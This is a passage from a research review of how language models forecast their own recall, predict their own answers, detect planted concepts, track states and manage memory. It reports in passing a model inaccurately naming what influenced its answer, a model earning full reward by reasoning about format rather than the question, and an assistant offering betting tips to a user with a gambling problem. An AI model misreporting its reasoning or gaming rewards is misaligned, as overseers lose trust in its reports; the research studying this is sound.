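which is true exactly when c is above t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points. This scoring rewards a model only if something inside it tracks c and can influence whether it answers.

### Signals that forecast recall

In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) gave models unfinished statements about films, songs, cities and football players, such as "The director of the movie Inception is". They trained linear probes on the activations at the statement's last token, before the model had produced any of the answer, to predict whether the model would recall the fact.

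The test for recall was lenient. A fact counted as known if more of the correct answer's tokens were among the model's 500 most probable tokens than in the least probable 30% of its vocabulary, and as forgotten if the reverse was true. So the probes predicted whether the right name was among the plausible candidates, not whether the model would say it.

The last column of the table gives the chance that a probe scored a randomly chosen known fact above a randomly chosen forgotten one. Guessing would give 0.5.

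| Model | Baseline accuracy | Probe accuracy | Known ranked above forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 82% | 82% | 0.55 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 80% | 83% | 0.84 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 75% | 83% | 0.86 |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 67% | 79% | 0.85 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 51% | 82% | 0.90 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 56% | 83% | 0.90 |

In Pythia, the probe's advantage over the baseline grows with size, but mainly because the baseline falls as larger models recall more facts. The last column is a fairer comparison. It rises sharply between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters and barely changes after that. In saved versions of the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the signal was absent before training, emerged early and then levelled off. The Pythia models were trained only to predict text, so that training alone can produce a signal that forecasts recall.

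The signal is more specific than recognition of a name. For about half the names in the dataset, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters recalled at least one fact and failed to recall at least one other. Context also affects the signal. Putting other facts about the same film or person before the statement lowered probe accuracy from 82% to 65%, while an unrelated sentence lowered it only to 79%.

Fame might explain some of the result, because any model is more likely to know facts about a famous film. The *Self-Awareness* post's test with BigBot and OmegaStar would help check this. If Gemma's activations predict Pythia's recall as well as they predict Gemma's, the signal reflects how well known the facts are rather than what Gemma knows. Tamoyan and colleagues say that nobody knows which components build or use the signal.

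There is better evidence that models use signals about names. A *feature* is a pattern in the activations that responds to one recognisable thing. Tamoyan and colleagues describe work by Ferrando and colleagues (2024), who found features that distinguish known names from unknown ones and showed that chat models use them to decline questions about unknown people and things. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* describes a similar experiment on Claude with an invented person, Michael Batkin. Claude declined to answer a question about him, but made up plausible details when the researchers activated signals of familiarity.

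A very simple self-model is enough to make a system decline some questions, because the signal only has to register whether a name is familiar. That signal can be wrong in a predictable way, since a model may recognise a name and stop declining even though it lacks the particular fact. Lindsey notes that in Claude, the mechanism that registers whether a name is known seems to work separately from the one that retrieves information about it.

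In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) used next-token prediction to train models on the diaries of invented people. Each diary had one to eight entries, each a separate training document. The training data also included example questions asking for all of someone's entries, with the answers. When asked about diarists not covered by these examples, small models recalled a seemingly random number of entries. With enough parameters and enough diarists in the training data, models recalled the right number, and long diaries were no harder than short ones.

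But the number of entries Tom wrote is also a fact about Tom. In this experiment it always equalled the number the model had memorised, so a model could learn when to stop without representing anything about its own memory. An experiment could separate the two numbers by telling a model that Tom wrote five entries and training it on only three.

### Knowing a fact and judging a statement

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues) describes one way in which learning to predict text can lead a model to distinguish true statements from false ones. In the paper's training data, true statements tend to appear together, as do false ones. A model that detects an error can therefore predict the rest of the text better, because more errors are likely to follow. To detect the error, it has to compare the text with what it has stored. A one-layer model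 trained on such data learned to represent true and false statements differently.

This signal is about the text and may not match the model's own answer. The Decoder's article *AI models don't have a unified "self"* reports that Claude uses one mechanism to know that bananas are yellow and an unconnected one to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. The article is based on experiments at Anthropic, which Josh Batson, a researcher there, discussed with *MIT Technology Review*. The technical source is probably *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study, co-authored by Batson, of how attention uses features.

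Batson compares a model that contradicts itself to a book with praise for pizza on one page and pasta on another. Nobody would ask which one the book really prefers. If he is right, a model may have no single store of knowledge to monitor. When a model answers a question and then judges its own answer false, two mechanisms may have given different results, and the model may not have changed its mind or detected a mistake. Confidence in one mechanism's result would then be little evidence about the other's.

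### The Delegate Game

When asked how confident it is, a model may just copy how people talk about confidence. Ackerman (2025) avoided this problem in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* by adapting a method from research on animals, which can't describe their confidence but can decline a trial when they are unsure.

Each model first took an ordinary test of what it knew. It then saw a record of 50 practice questions, which showed its own answers and whether an imaginary teammate had been right. For each new question, the model could answer or delegate to the teammate, and the goal was for the team to get as many questions right as possible. A model that can tell when it is likely to be wrong should delegate those questions.

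A model could also delegate questions that look hard to anyone. To allow for this, Ackerman used a *partial correlation*, which measures how strongly two things are related after removing what a third explains. With a single third variable, it is

r(x, y given z) = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)).

Here x is whether the model got the question right in the ordinary test, y is whether it chose to answer in the game, and z is how easy the question looks. Suppose x and y have a correlation of 0.4, and each has a correlation of 0.5 with z. The partial correlation between x and y, controlling for z, is then 0.2. Ackerman's actual analysis controlled for several variables at once, including topic, question length and the share of characters that weren't letters. For the science questions, it also controlled for human ratings of difficulty. For some models, it also controlled for the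 model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

Many of the models were still more likely to delegate questions they had got wrong, but the effect was weak. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the highest partial correlation was 0.3, which accounts for about 9% of the remaining variation. Few models showed the effect on all four sets.

Whether a model answers a question correctly is an imperfect measure of its confidence, because a model can be confidently wrong. Ackerman therefore also used the entropy of the model's answer in the ordinary test, for models whose developers provide token probabilities. Entropy predicted delegation better than correctness did, with a partial correlation of nearly 0.5 in the best model. More recent models generally did better on both measures.

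Ackerman also found that the models often relied on misleading cues. Several delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they were better than average at those. Some, GPT-5 most of all, hardly ever delegated, even to a teammate with a perfect record. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet ever made the team more accurate than either member alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

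The results are good evidence that models can use a confidence signal for a purpose the prompt has just defined, which requires more than a fixed link between unfamiliar names and refusals. They are weaker evidence that the signal is private. Ackerman (2026), in a conference summary of the study, grants that the controls can't remove every surface cue and that developers may have trained the models to know some of their own strengths. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the trend among them suggests that current models would do better.

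### Predicting one's own answers

A model may know that it can answer a question without knowing what it will say. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether models know what they would say by asking about their answers to hypothetical prompts. For example, a model might be asked for the second letter of the answer it would give if prompted to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If it would say "Fuji", it has to work that out and give the letter "u" without writing the word first.

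Without special training, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on examples of its own behaviour, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same examples. On new kinds of prompts, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. When the roles were reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples.

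A trained model might have memorised a description of its habits, so the researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from Claude, without giving it new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. This suggests that the predictions depended on whatever produced its answers.

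This could be a simple process in which a model starts producing an answer internally and reads off one letter, without representing the answer as its own. That would explain why the models failed to predict properties of long outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user questioned it. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

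Lindsey cites an objection by Song and colleagues, who found that models predict each other better the more similar they are. A model is most similar to itself, and they found no further advantage when it predicts its own answers. On this view, having the same weights helps a model predict itself, much as an identical twin might be good at guessing what you would order in a restaurant.

In another game, Ackerman tested whether models could predict their own answers without being trained to. The model saw a question it had answered before, was told that its earlier answer was wrong, and had to choose a different one. It didn't see the earlier answer, so it had to work out what it would have said. The best models changed their answers only about half as much as they should have. Neither random choice nor added randomness nor a preference for implausible options could explain the changes in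 GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini. These were not the models that did best at delegating, so knowing whether they can answer a question and knowing what they would answer seem to be separate skills.

### Planted concepts

Lindsey's experiments test introspection in the strict sense by planting a concept in a model's activations. Claude Opus 4.1's hit rate was about 20%, which is meaningful only if the model rarely reports thoughts that nobody planted. When Lindsey planted nothing, none of the standard Claude models reported a thought in 100 trials, which would be unlikely if the true false-alarm rate were above about 3%.

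Lindsey tested whether planting a concept simply made the model say yes more often by asking it unrelated questions to which the answer was no. The planted concepts didn't produce more yes answers. He also tested whether the model was claiming to notice a thought only so that it could mention the word, by letting it talk about any concept it liked if it had noticed nothing. The hit rate hardly changed, at 18%. But the ability depended heavily on the explanation in the prompt. When he asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept.

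In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models. The models often noticed that something had happened but named the wrong concept, and 75% of the wrong names from Qwen3-235B were "apple". The other wrong guesses also tended to be concrete, pleasant words. Mentioning the planted word earlier in the conversation helped the models name it much more than it helped them notice it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect an anomaly without detecting its content, and name the concept only because the planted pattern makes them likely to say that word.

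Their other controls show that a false-alarm rate of zero can be misleading. They planted a concept at the layer where Qwen noticed planted concepts most often, then asked the model whether it felt as though it had hands. At one strength, it answered yes 29% of the time. It also agreed in 16% of coherent answers that Donald Trump was planting thoughts in a cow. It reported planted thoughts more often than it agreed to either of these, so some real detection remains. But that rate should be compared with how often the planted concept makes the model agree to other nonsense, as well as with how often an undisturbed model says yes.

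The table also includes results from Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, who studied Gemma 3 27B.

| Model | Noticed a planted concept | Noticed and named it | False alarms with nothing planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | at least 20% | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4–54%, depending on layer | 1–14% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4–32%, depending on layer | 1–13% | 0 of 50 |
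| Gemma 3 27B | 11% | 5% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusal signal removed | 64% | 24% | 7% |
| Gemma 3 27B, base version | about 40% | not a meaningful measure | 42% |

Signal detection theory separates how well a system can tell two cases apart from how willing it is to say yes. Its measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. For the base version of Gemma, d′ is about zero, because it claimed to notice a thought equally often whether or not there was one. For the version without the refusal signal, d′ is about 1.8. That version noticed planted concepts almost six times as often as the ordinary one, but it needn't have been more sensitive. If the ordinary model's true false-alarm rate were 0.1%, it would have nearly the same d′ and only be more reluctant to say yes.

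### How Gemma detects a disturbance

Macar and colleagues traced the detection to two groups of features in Gemma's MLP modules. The first group, which they call *gates*, is in the later layers and pushes the model toward answering "No" by default. The second is a very large group in earlier layers, where each feature responds to changes in a particular direction. A planted concept activates some of these earlier features, which suppress the gates. Once the gates are weak enough, the model can answer "Yes".

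To test this, the researchers planted a concept but reset the strongest gates to their normal activity, and the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They planted the concepts more strongly here than in the trials in the table. When they planted nothing but set the gates to their suppressed levels, the model reported a thought in up to 25% of trials. When they planted a concept and began the model's answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about", resetting the gates had a much smaller effect on whether the model named the right concept. So noticing a planted concept and naming it depend on largely different mechanisms, as Lederman and Mahowald had concluded from behaviour.

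Next-token training alone didn't produce this ability in Gemma, and the gates' characteristic response was much weaker in the base version. Among the public versions of OLMo 3.1, the base version and the one trained on example answers both had many false alarms. Detection became reliable only after preference training, which shows a model pairs of answers and teaches it to favour the better one. When Macar and colleagues repeated this step, training on only the better answers didn't work, and neither did randomly swapping which answer counted as better.

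Preference data from any one subject area was enough for the models to learn to detect planted concepts, so they didn't need examples about introspection. It isn't clear why comparing answers should have this effect. Pythia learned the signal that forecasts recall at a different stage, when it was trained on prediction. A model can therefore acquire a state that varies with its knowledge at one stage of training and the ability to report reliably on its states at another.

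### Whether privileged access is enough

In May 2026, Singh and colleagues argued that experiments like these set the bar too low. Many of them aim to show privileged access, in the sense that an observer couldn't get the reported information from the input. Singh and colleagues accept that introspection requires this, but deny that it is sufficient. They write the requirement in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. For an input t, activations h(t) and a label y,

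I(t; y) should be low and I(h(t); y) should be high.

An ordinary run can't meet the literal version of this condition, because the network computes its activations from the input, so they can't reveal more about the label than the input does. The condition makes sense if it refers to what an observer could work out without the network's weights. A planted concept meets even the literal version, because the prompt doesn't reveal what the experimenter did.

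Some apparent successes don't meet even the weaker version. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models a false claim, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and used the activations to measure how strongly the models represented each answer. The models then had to predict which of three groups the resulting score fell into. Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time. A probe given only the input vectors for "France" and "Rome" was right 57% of the time. The probe had no access to the rest of the prompt or to any later processing, so Gemma's success doesn't show that it was monitoring a conflict between two answers.

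In their own test with planted concepts and manipulated prompts, Singh and colleagues also let models choose between a changed prompt, changed activations and no change. Llama 3.1 70B scored close to chance and usually chose changed activations. Gemma usually chose no change. This shows that the models couldn't identify the cause of the anomaly, but it is weaker evidence that they failed to detect an internal anomaly, since a person can notice a strange mood without knowing whether a drug or a conversation caused it.

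Singh and colleagues' objection in principle would remain even if models passed this test. A language model does everything with its activations, including deciding whether a film review is positive, and nobody calls that introspection. They would reserve the word for a *second-order* process, which takes another of the system's own computations as its subject. They expect such a process to have partly separate circuits and to fail in its own way. A failure in the ordinary process makes the answer wrong, while a failure in the second-order process may leave the answer right but the confidence in it misplaced.

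Separate circuits aren't enough to establish introspection either. Claude's mechanism for recognizing known names is separate from retrieval and has its own failures, such as treating Michael Batkin as familiar. But it may respond only to the name, in which case it isn't monitoring retrieval. Researchers also have to show what the mechanism takes as its input. Singh and colleagues credit Macar and colleagues with first steps toward this, but think the circuit Macar and colleagues describe could still be an ordinary anomaly detector.

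### Looking for the cause of a self-report

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for mechanistic evidence that a model's report comes from the process it describes. They trained models to make choices for fictional characters. One character, Gregor Samsa, might choose between washing machines according to hidden weights on noise, price and three other attributes. The training data contained only the choices. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model to state the weights and compared its answer with the weights its choices implied.

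A Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters learned to choose well long before it could report its preferences accurately. At training step 1,000, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. By step 3,000 the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, without any training in reporting. Over the same period, the information about preferences moved to earlier layers. A 14-billion-parameter model that normally couldn't report its preferences did so much more accurately when the researchers trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers. One explanation is that the parts of the network that put information into words can use only what is available in early enough layers.

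The researchers then built 32 pairs of models that made similar choices, in which one model's reports were accurate and the other's were not. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting, and measured how similar the two patterns were. The average similarity was 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others. Reporting depended most on layer 38 in both groups. Choosing also depended most on layer 38 in the accurate models, but on layer 49 in the others.

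This is evidence for what Lindsey calls grounding, because the accurate reports and the choices seem to have a common cause. It doesn't yet show a second-order process, for which Singh and colleagues want a monitor that is partly separate from what it monitors. Atkinson and colleagues found that choosing and reporting overlap. That overlap would fit the criterion if a separate mechanism read the same stored preferences, but the similarity score can't show whether such a mechanism exists.

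There are also two reasons for caution about the 32 pairs. All the accurate models were built on the network from step 3,000 and all the inaccurate ones on the network from step 1,000, so the difference in similarity might reflect longer training rather than accuracy itself. The preferences also belonged to a character, Gregor Samsa, so a model could learn them as facts about him and use those facts both to choose for him and to describe him, without representing anything about itself.

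Researchers could apply the same method to knowledge by testing whether a model's statement that it knows who directed a film depends on the activations that produce the director's name. The statement may not depend on those activations in Claude, where recognising a name and retrieving facts about it seem to be separate.

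## Training state tracking, memory management and self-prediction on purpose

The Pythia models learned a signal that predicts their own recall, although nobody trained them to. Developers can also train an ability deliberately by scoring a model on it. Researchers have trained models this way to track the state of a puzzle, decide what to keep in memory, and answer questions about their own behaviour.

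### Adding the state to the loss

Next-token training rewards a model for tracking the state only when the state affects the text. The most direct remedy is to train the model to predict the state as well. Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, using small Rubik's cubes with 24 coloured squares and standard ones with 54. Their transformers read the colours of a scrambled cube and then predicted the moves of a shortest solution. Each move rearranges the squares, but the input never gave the new colours, so the models had to work them out.

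To train on the state, the researchers added a small classifier for each square, which predicted its colour after every move:

L = L_moves + L_state, with L_state = −(1/P) Σᵢ log p(colour of square i).

P is the number of squares. Some models learned moves and colours together. Others first learned colours from random moves and then learned to solve cubes. Some models of each type then had a round of reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for solving the cube and 0 for failing.

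The table gives the share of standard cubes that the models solved using at most three moves more than the minimum.

| Training | Half the data | All the data | Half the data, then reinforcement learning on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves only | 14.7% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| Colours first, then moves | 23.5% | 24.2% | 27.9% |
| Colours and moves together | 25.7% | 26.8% | 29.6% |

The models in the last row trained on the same cubes as those in the first, so they benefited from being told the colours, not from extra puzzles. Probes also read the squares more accurately in models trained on colours. When the researchers overwrote the represented cube with a different one, these models more often chose a move that suited the new cube. So the extra loss both stored the state in the activations and made the models rely on it.

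The study's title makes a narrower claim, that a better world model helps a system gain more from reinforcement learning. In the table, reinforcement learning added about four points to models trained on colours and two to the others. For each cube size, Gupta and colleagues also built 41 models that differed only in how much they had practised predicting colours. On the small cube, a model without this practice solved almost nothing, and reinforcement learning couldn't help because there were hardly any successes to reward. The model with the most practice went from 12.9% accuracy before reinforcement learning to 37.7% after.

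The evidence from the standard cube is weaker. On its easier scrambles, reinforcement learning added 6.4 points for models with no colour practice and 6.1 for those with the most. The correlation between probe accuracy and the gain was 0.35 across all 41 models, and rose to 0.84 only after the researchers left out the seven with the lowest probe accuracy. They argue that these seven gained a lot because they started so low. That is plausible, but the clearer benefit of colour practice on this cube was a better starting point, 38.3% instead of 12.1%.

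When the total amount of data is fixed, colour practice also leaves less for practice at solving cubes. Under that limit, the models trained longest did best when about an eighth of the data was for colour practice.

A bigger obstacle is that someone has to supply the correct state. A simulator can calculate every square of a cube, but a novel doesn't come with a list of where everything is after each sentence. Computer code is a promising exception, because running a program shows the value of each variable. The earlier gains in tracking from training on code came without these labels.

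### Predicting several tokens ahead

Ordinary text does supply later tokens, and these also carry information about the state. In *multi-token prediction*, a model predicts the next K tokens from the same position:

L = −Σₙ Σₖ₌₁ᴷ log p(tₙ₊ₖ | t₁ … tₙ).

When K = 1, this is the ordinary next-token loss. A larger K adds terms that penalise the model for ignoring facts that matter a few tokens later, even if those facts don't affect the next token.

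Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, found that these terms make the representations of positions with the same future more similar. In transformers trained to find routes through a random network, they compared positions where the next token differed but the one after it matched. Under ordinary training, the vectors at these positions were only 0.03 more similar than random pairs. Training to predict two tokens raised that difference to 0.21.

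The same pull can create false shortcuts. Suppose the training data contains only two routes, A → C → E and B → D → E. When a model at A learns to predict that it will reach E in two steps, it strengthens everything that leads to E, including D. In a small linear model, this made a move from A to D more likely, although no route connected them.

When training covered four tokens, the probability of one such illegal move in the larger models rose from about 3 to 10 in 100,000, and the total probability of legal moves fell from 99.5% to 98.5%. These changes are small, but one illegal move ruins a route. If the rates held at every step and the model sampled its moves, a 20-step route would stay legal 74% of the time, down from 90%.

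Zhong and colleagues reduced the problem by adding two losses. One trains the model's forecast of a later position to match the vector it computes there after reading the real tokens in between. The other ties the forecast to the vector for the correct token. With both losses, the total for legal moves recovered to 99.0%.

They then tried the method on the shortest taxi routes in Manhattan, the data on which earlier models had learned an incoherent map. With eight tokens and the added losses, the compression score, which measures whether the model treats two routes to the same place alike, rose from 0.11 to 0.14. The share of trips the model completed despite occasional forced detours rose from 69% to 73%. Both gains are only about twice what sampling noise could produce, and the model did worse on one test of telling different places apart. In the original taxi experiments, a model trained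 on random walks reached a compression score of 0.50. That model had much more data, as well as more variety in it, but the comparison suggests that looking further ahead can't make up for training routes that never leave the shortest path.

### Predicting the next internal state

Language models seem to answer questions about boxes by looking back at the relevant sentences, not by updating a record as they read. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, designed a training objective, NextLat, that discourages this. A small second network receives the transformer's final vector at one position, h(t), along with the next token, x(t+1). It has to predict the transformer's final vector at the next position:

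ĥ(t+1) = f(h(t), x(t+1)).

The loss grows with the distance between the prediction and the real vector. Another term compares the token probabilities that the two vectors produce.

In the text "Ben moved the key from the box to the drawer. The key is in the", the transformer's vector at the last word has to favour "drawer". The transformer can get the key's location by attending to the first sentence, but the small network has only the previous vector and the word "the". Its prediction can succeed only if the previous vector already contains the key's location, so training pushes the transformer to carry that fact forward.

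Teoh and colleagues prove that if the next-token probabilities and the predicted vectors are both exactly right, h(t) must be a belief state. h(t) gives the probabilities for the next token. Combining h(t) with any token gives the next vector, which gives the probabilities for the token after that, and so on to the end of the text. h(t) must therefore contain everything in the past that matters for the future. Next-token training alone does not guarantee this.

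A network could also make its vectors easy to predict by making them all the same. The next-token loss discourages this, since identical vectors give identical predictions. The training method also stops the training signal from adjusting the target vector to fit the forecast.

NextLat can't remove the limits of a fixed number of layers, because the transformer still computes each vector in a single pass and the small network is thrown away after training. Under the standard assumption about TC⁰ and NC¹, it therefore can't meet the theorem's conditions on the five-ball problem with arbitrarily many swaps. NextLat may also make the transformer worse at recalling exact names or numbers, because one vector can't store every detail of a long document and looking back is a good way to find them.

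Teoh and colleagues report better results with NextLat than with next-token training on tests of world modelling, reasoning, planning and language modelling. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) has since used the same objective to train language models on limited data. Zhu distinguishes world models that predict observations from those that predict how a learned representation will change. NextLat applies the second approach, long familiar in robotics and games, to text.

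### Learning what to keep

A running record becomes essential when the system loses access to the original text. An assistant that works for days will read more than fits in its context, so something has to decide what to save. The value of a note depends on how likely the system is to need the fact and how much the note would help:

value = q × (c₁ − c₀).

Here q is the chance that the fact will matter, and c₁ and c₀ are the chances of getting it right with and without the note. A model might need the capital of France half the time, but if it already answers correctly 99% of the time, a perfect note is worth only 0.005. The location of a key in an invented house may matter just 10% of the time. If a note raises accuracy from 25% to 95%, it is worth 0.07, fourteen times as much.

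Learning these values is hard because the benefit of a note comes long after the decision to write it. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) tested whether that delay matters for an agent that carries a summary of limited size from one stretch of experience to the next. In one version, later losses could not influence how the agent learned to write its summary. This version still beat an agent with no memory on a task of recalling counts, so a summary can help even when the writing isn't trained on its consequences. The full system, which included that training, beat both.

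Memory can also hurt performance. In a maze, one variant of the system kept getting worse until it performed below the agent with no memory. The decline disappeared when the researchers wiped its memory before each attempt, so something in the stored summary was misleading it.

Other systems store everything outside the model and train the model to search it. *From Passive Retrieval to Active Memory Navigation* (2026) describes NapMem, in which an agent can consult raw conversations, short records, topic histories and a profile of the user. Access to these sources did not guarantee that the agent used them well. Without training, it averaged 48.4 on three benchmarks, below the 54.1 of a version that was simply given retrieved text. That gap came from one benchmark, and the untrained agent scored slightly higher on the other two. With reinforcement learning, the agent's average rose to 62.7.

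An agent also has to judge whether an old memory fits the present. *MemHarness* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach an agent to accept a memory, adapt it or reject it. Each memory comes with a description of the situation it came from. In a simulated household, the agent succeeded on 85.2% of tasks with these descriptions and 80.0% without them. But random descriptions still gave 84.3%, so most of the gain didn't depend on the description matching the memory. In a simulated shop, the true descriptions gave 75.6%, random ones 73.6% and none 73.0%, which is better evidence that their content mattered.

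When the researchers changed a fact so that a household memory no longer matched the situation, the agent rejected the memory in only 6.4% of cases, up from 0.6%. It adapted the memory in 56% of cases and used it unchanged in 37%. Some changes may not have required a different action, but the agent often seems to have missed the mismatch.

Keeping a fact is also different from bringing it up at the right time. In *Remember When It Matters* (2026), a separate memory agent keeps notes and decides at each step whether to send the main agent a reminder. The main agent did better when it saw all the notes at every step than when it had none, but it scored 2.8 points lower than with selective reminders.

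An agent sometimes does better when its past reasoning is removed from its context. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) compared ways of doing this on 80 tasks. The average reward was 0.63 when the agent kept all its reasoning and 0.72 when the researchers deleted all of it. A selective rule based on entropy scored 0.74, but with 80 tasks the difference from 0.72 is too small to mean much. Random selection scored about 0.68.

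The gains came mostly from security and web tasks. On coding, deleting everything made no difference, and the selective rule did slightly worse than keeping everything. The overall result fits the evidence that models repeat their own errors when those errors stay in the context, though a shorter context could help for other reasons.

### Whether memory management needs a self-model

In these systems, the limit on memory is a fact about the agent, but the agent doesn't necessarily have to represent it. *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself* (Waites, 2026) describes an agent that has no information about the second program managing its memory. That program counts the tokens in the agent's context. When the count passes a threshold, the program pauses the agent, copies its memory, has a language model summarise the copy, puts the summary back and restarts the agent.

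Waites tested this by triggering a summary after a single message and then asking the agent whether it had experienced "compaction", the usual name for this process. The agent explained the term correctly but said it hadn't happened yet. It agreed that its context contained a summary, but insisted that the system had supplied it as a briefing at the start of the conversation. When Waites added one line to the context giving the number of compactions so far, the agent answered correctly.

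This was an informal test of one agent, but the mistake has a clear cause. To notice the compaction through introspection, the agent would have had to remember a time before the summary, and compaction had removed that memory. The agent needed an outside record, and a single number was enough.

Besides helping an agent answer questions about compaction, that number can give it a reason to distrust its memory. An agent that knows it is working from the fifth summary is less likely to mistake it for a complete briefing. Waites imagines someone who mentions a gambling problem and then talks about sport for four hours. The summaries keep the sport and lose the problem, and the assistant later offers betting tips. Waites's own remedy is to "pin" important passages so that the second program copies them word for word.

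Memory management doesn't require the agent to model its own limits. If the limit never changes, reinforcement learning can produce a good policy that doesn't represent the limit, just as a driver can learn to park one car without knowing its length. If the limit varies, the agent needs to know the current limit, which other software can provide as text.

The chance of getting a fact right without a note, c₀, is harder to supply from outside because it depends on what the model has learned. A recall signal like Pythia's could help estimate it, but a model might manage without one by following a general rule such as "save names and numbers from this conversation". To test this, researchers could give an agent a mixture of famous and obscure facts with room to save only half of them. If it saved the facts it couldn't recall, and a model with different gaps in its knowledge saved different ones,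 the agent's policy would depend on knowledge of itself.

### Nine ways to predict oneself

Zeng and colleagues built the broadest test of whether models can answer questions about their own behaviour. Its nine tasks use examples from datasets on mathematics, coding, safety and social bias. For each question, the researchers first run the model several times to see what it does, then ask it separately what it would do.

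A high score can be misleading. If edits to a prompt change a model's answer only 5% of the time, the model can be right 95% of the time by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a dummy predictor that knows the model's overall habits but ignores the particular example:

skill = score − dummy score.

A skill of 0 means that the model does no better than the dummy, and skill can't exceed 1. The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average skill of 0.147.

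The mistaken denials by GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about the arithmetic problem came from one of these tasks. In another error, Claude Opus 4.7 misidentified which part of a prompt most influenced its answer. The prompt asked how many hours two people need to finish a jigsaw puzzle and told the model to give a smaller number than the calculation suggested. The model ignored that instruction in all five runs and gave the correct answer, 1, but when asked, it named the instruction as the biggest influence. Removing the instruction didn't change the answer, while removing the request for an answer in hours changed it every time. The model seems to have picked the part that looked important rather than the part that affected its answer.

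The researchers then trained three models with reinforcement learning. Another language model proposed edits to prompts from about 100 other datasets, and the model in training answered the original and edited prompts to establish whether each edit changed its answer. It then earned a reward for predicting whether edits would change its answers, plus a bonus for using the required format. The table shows skill before and after training on all the task types.

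| Question to the model | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would this edit change your answer? | −0.11 → 0.00 | −0.07 → −0.09 | 0.08 → −0.03 |
| What would you write? | 0.17 → 0.24 | 0.49 → 0.45 | 0.34 → 0.48 |
| How likely is this edit to change your answer? | −0.11 → −0.02 | −0.07 → −0.07 | −0.05 → −0.04 |
| How likely are you to be correct? | −0.05 → 0.03 | −0.03 → 0.00 | 0.01 → −0.04 |
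| How confident would you be? | −0.26 → −0.10 | −0.08 → −0.06 | −0.22 → −0.03 |
| Which of three edits is most likely to change your answer? | −0.06 → 0.11 | 0.07 → 0.11 | 0.06 → 0.07 |
| Which part of the prompt affects your answer most? | −0.03 → −0.02 | 0.03 → 0.04 | 0.03 → 0.10 |
| Write an edit that would change your answer | 0.49 → 0.59 | 0.57 → 0.64 | 0.57 → 0.66 |
| How often would your output have this feature? | −0.12 → −0.01 | 0.05 → 0.06 | −0.10 → −0.04 |
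| **Average** | −0.01 → 0.09 | 0.11 → 0.12 | 0.08 → 0.13 |

All three averages rose, but they depend heavily on two tasks, predicting the full output and writing an edit. The dummy scores zero on both, so any partial success counts as skill. Across the other seven tasks, the average skill after training is almost exactly zero in all three models, which is still an improvement, especially for Llama, which started at −0.10. Matching the dummy also takes some knowledge, because the model has to learn its own overall habits, which the dummy already has. But on these seven tasks, training mostly taught the models what they usually do, and little about when they would do something else.

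Part of the improvement came from models giving readable answers more often, rather than from better self-prediction. The benchmark gives unreadable answers the worst possible score, and some models often failed to produce a readable answer before training. When Zeng and colleagues separated the two effects on the raw scores, better predictions accounted for 88% of Qwen's improvement, 45% of Llama's and 38% of GPT-OSS's.

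A model can score well on self-prediction with little self-knowledge. In one example near the end of training, GPT-OSS was asked how confident it would be in its answer to a question. It reasoned that the request was straightforward and reported a confidence of 0.95. It earned the full reward, even though its reasoning was about the format of the request rather than the question.

### How far the training carries over

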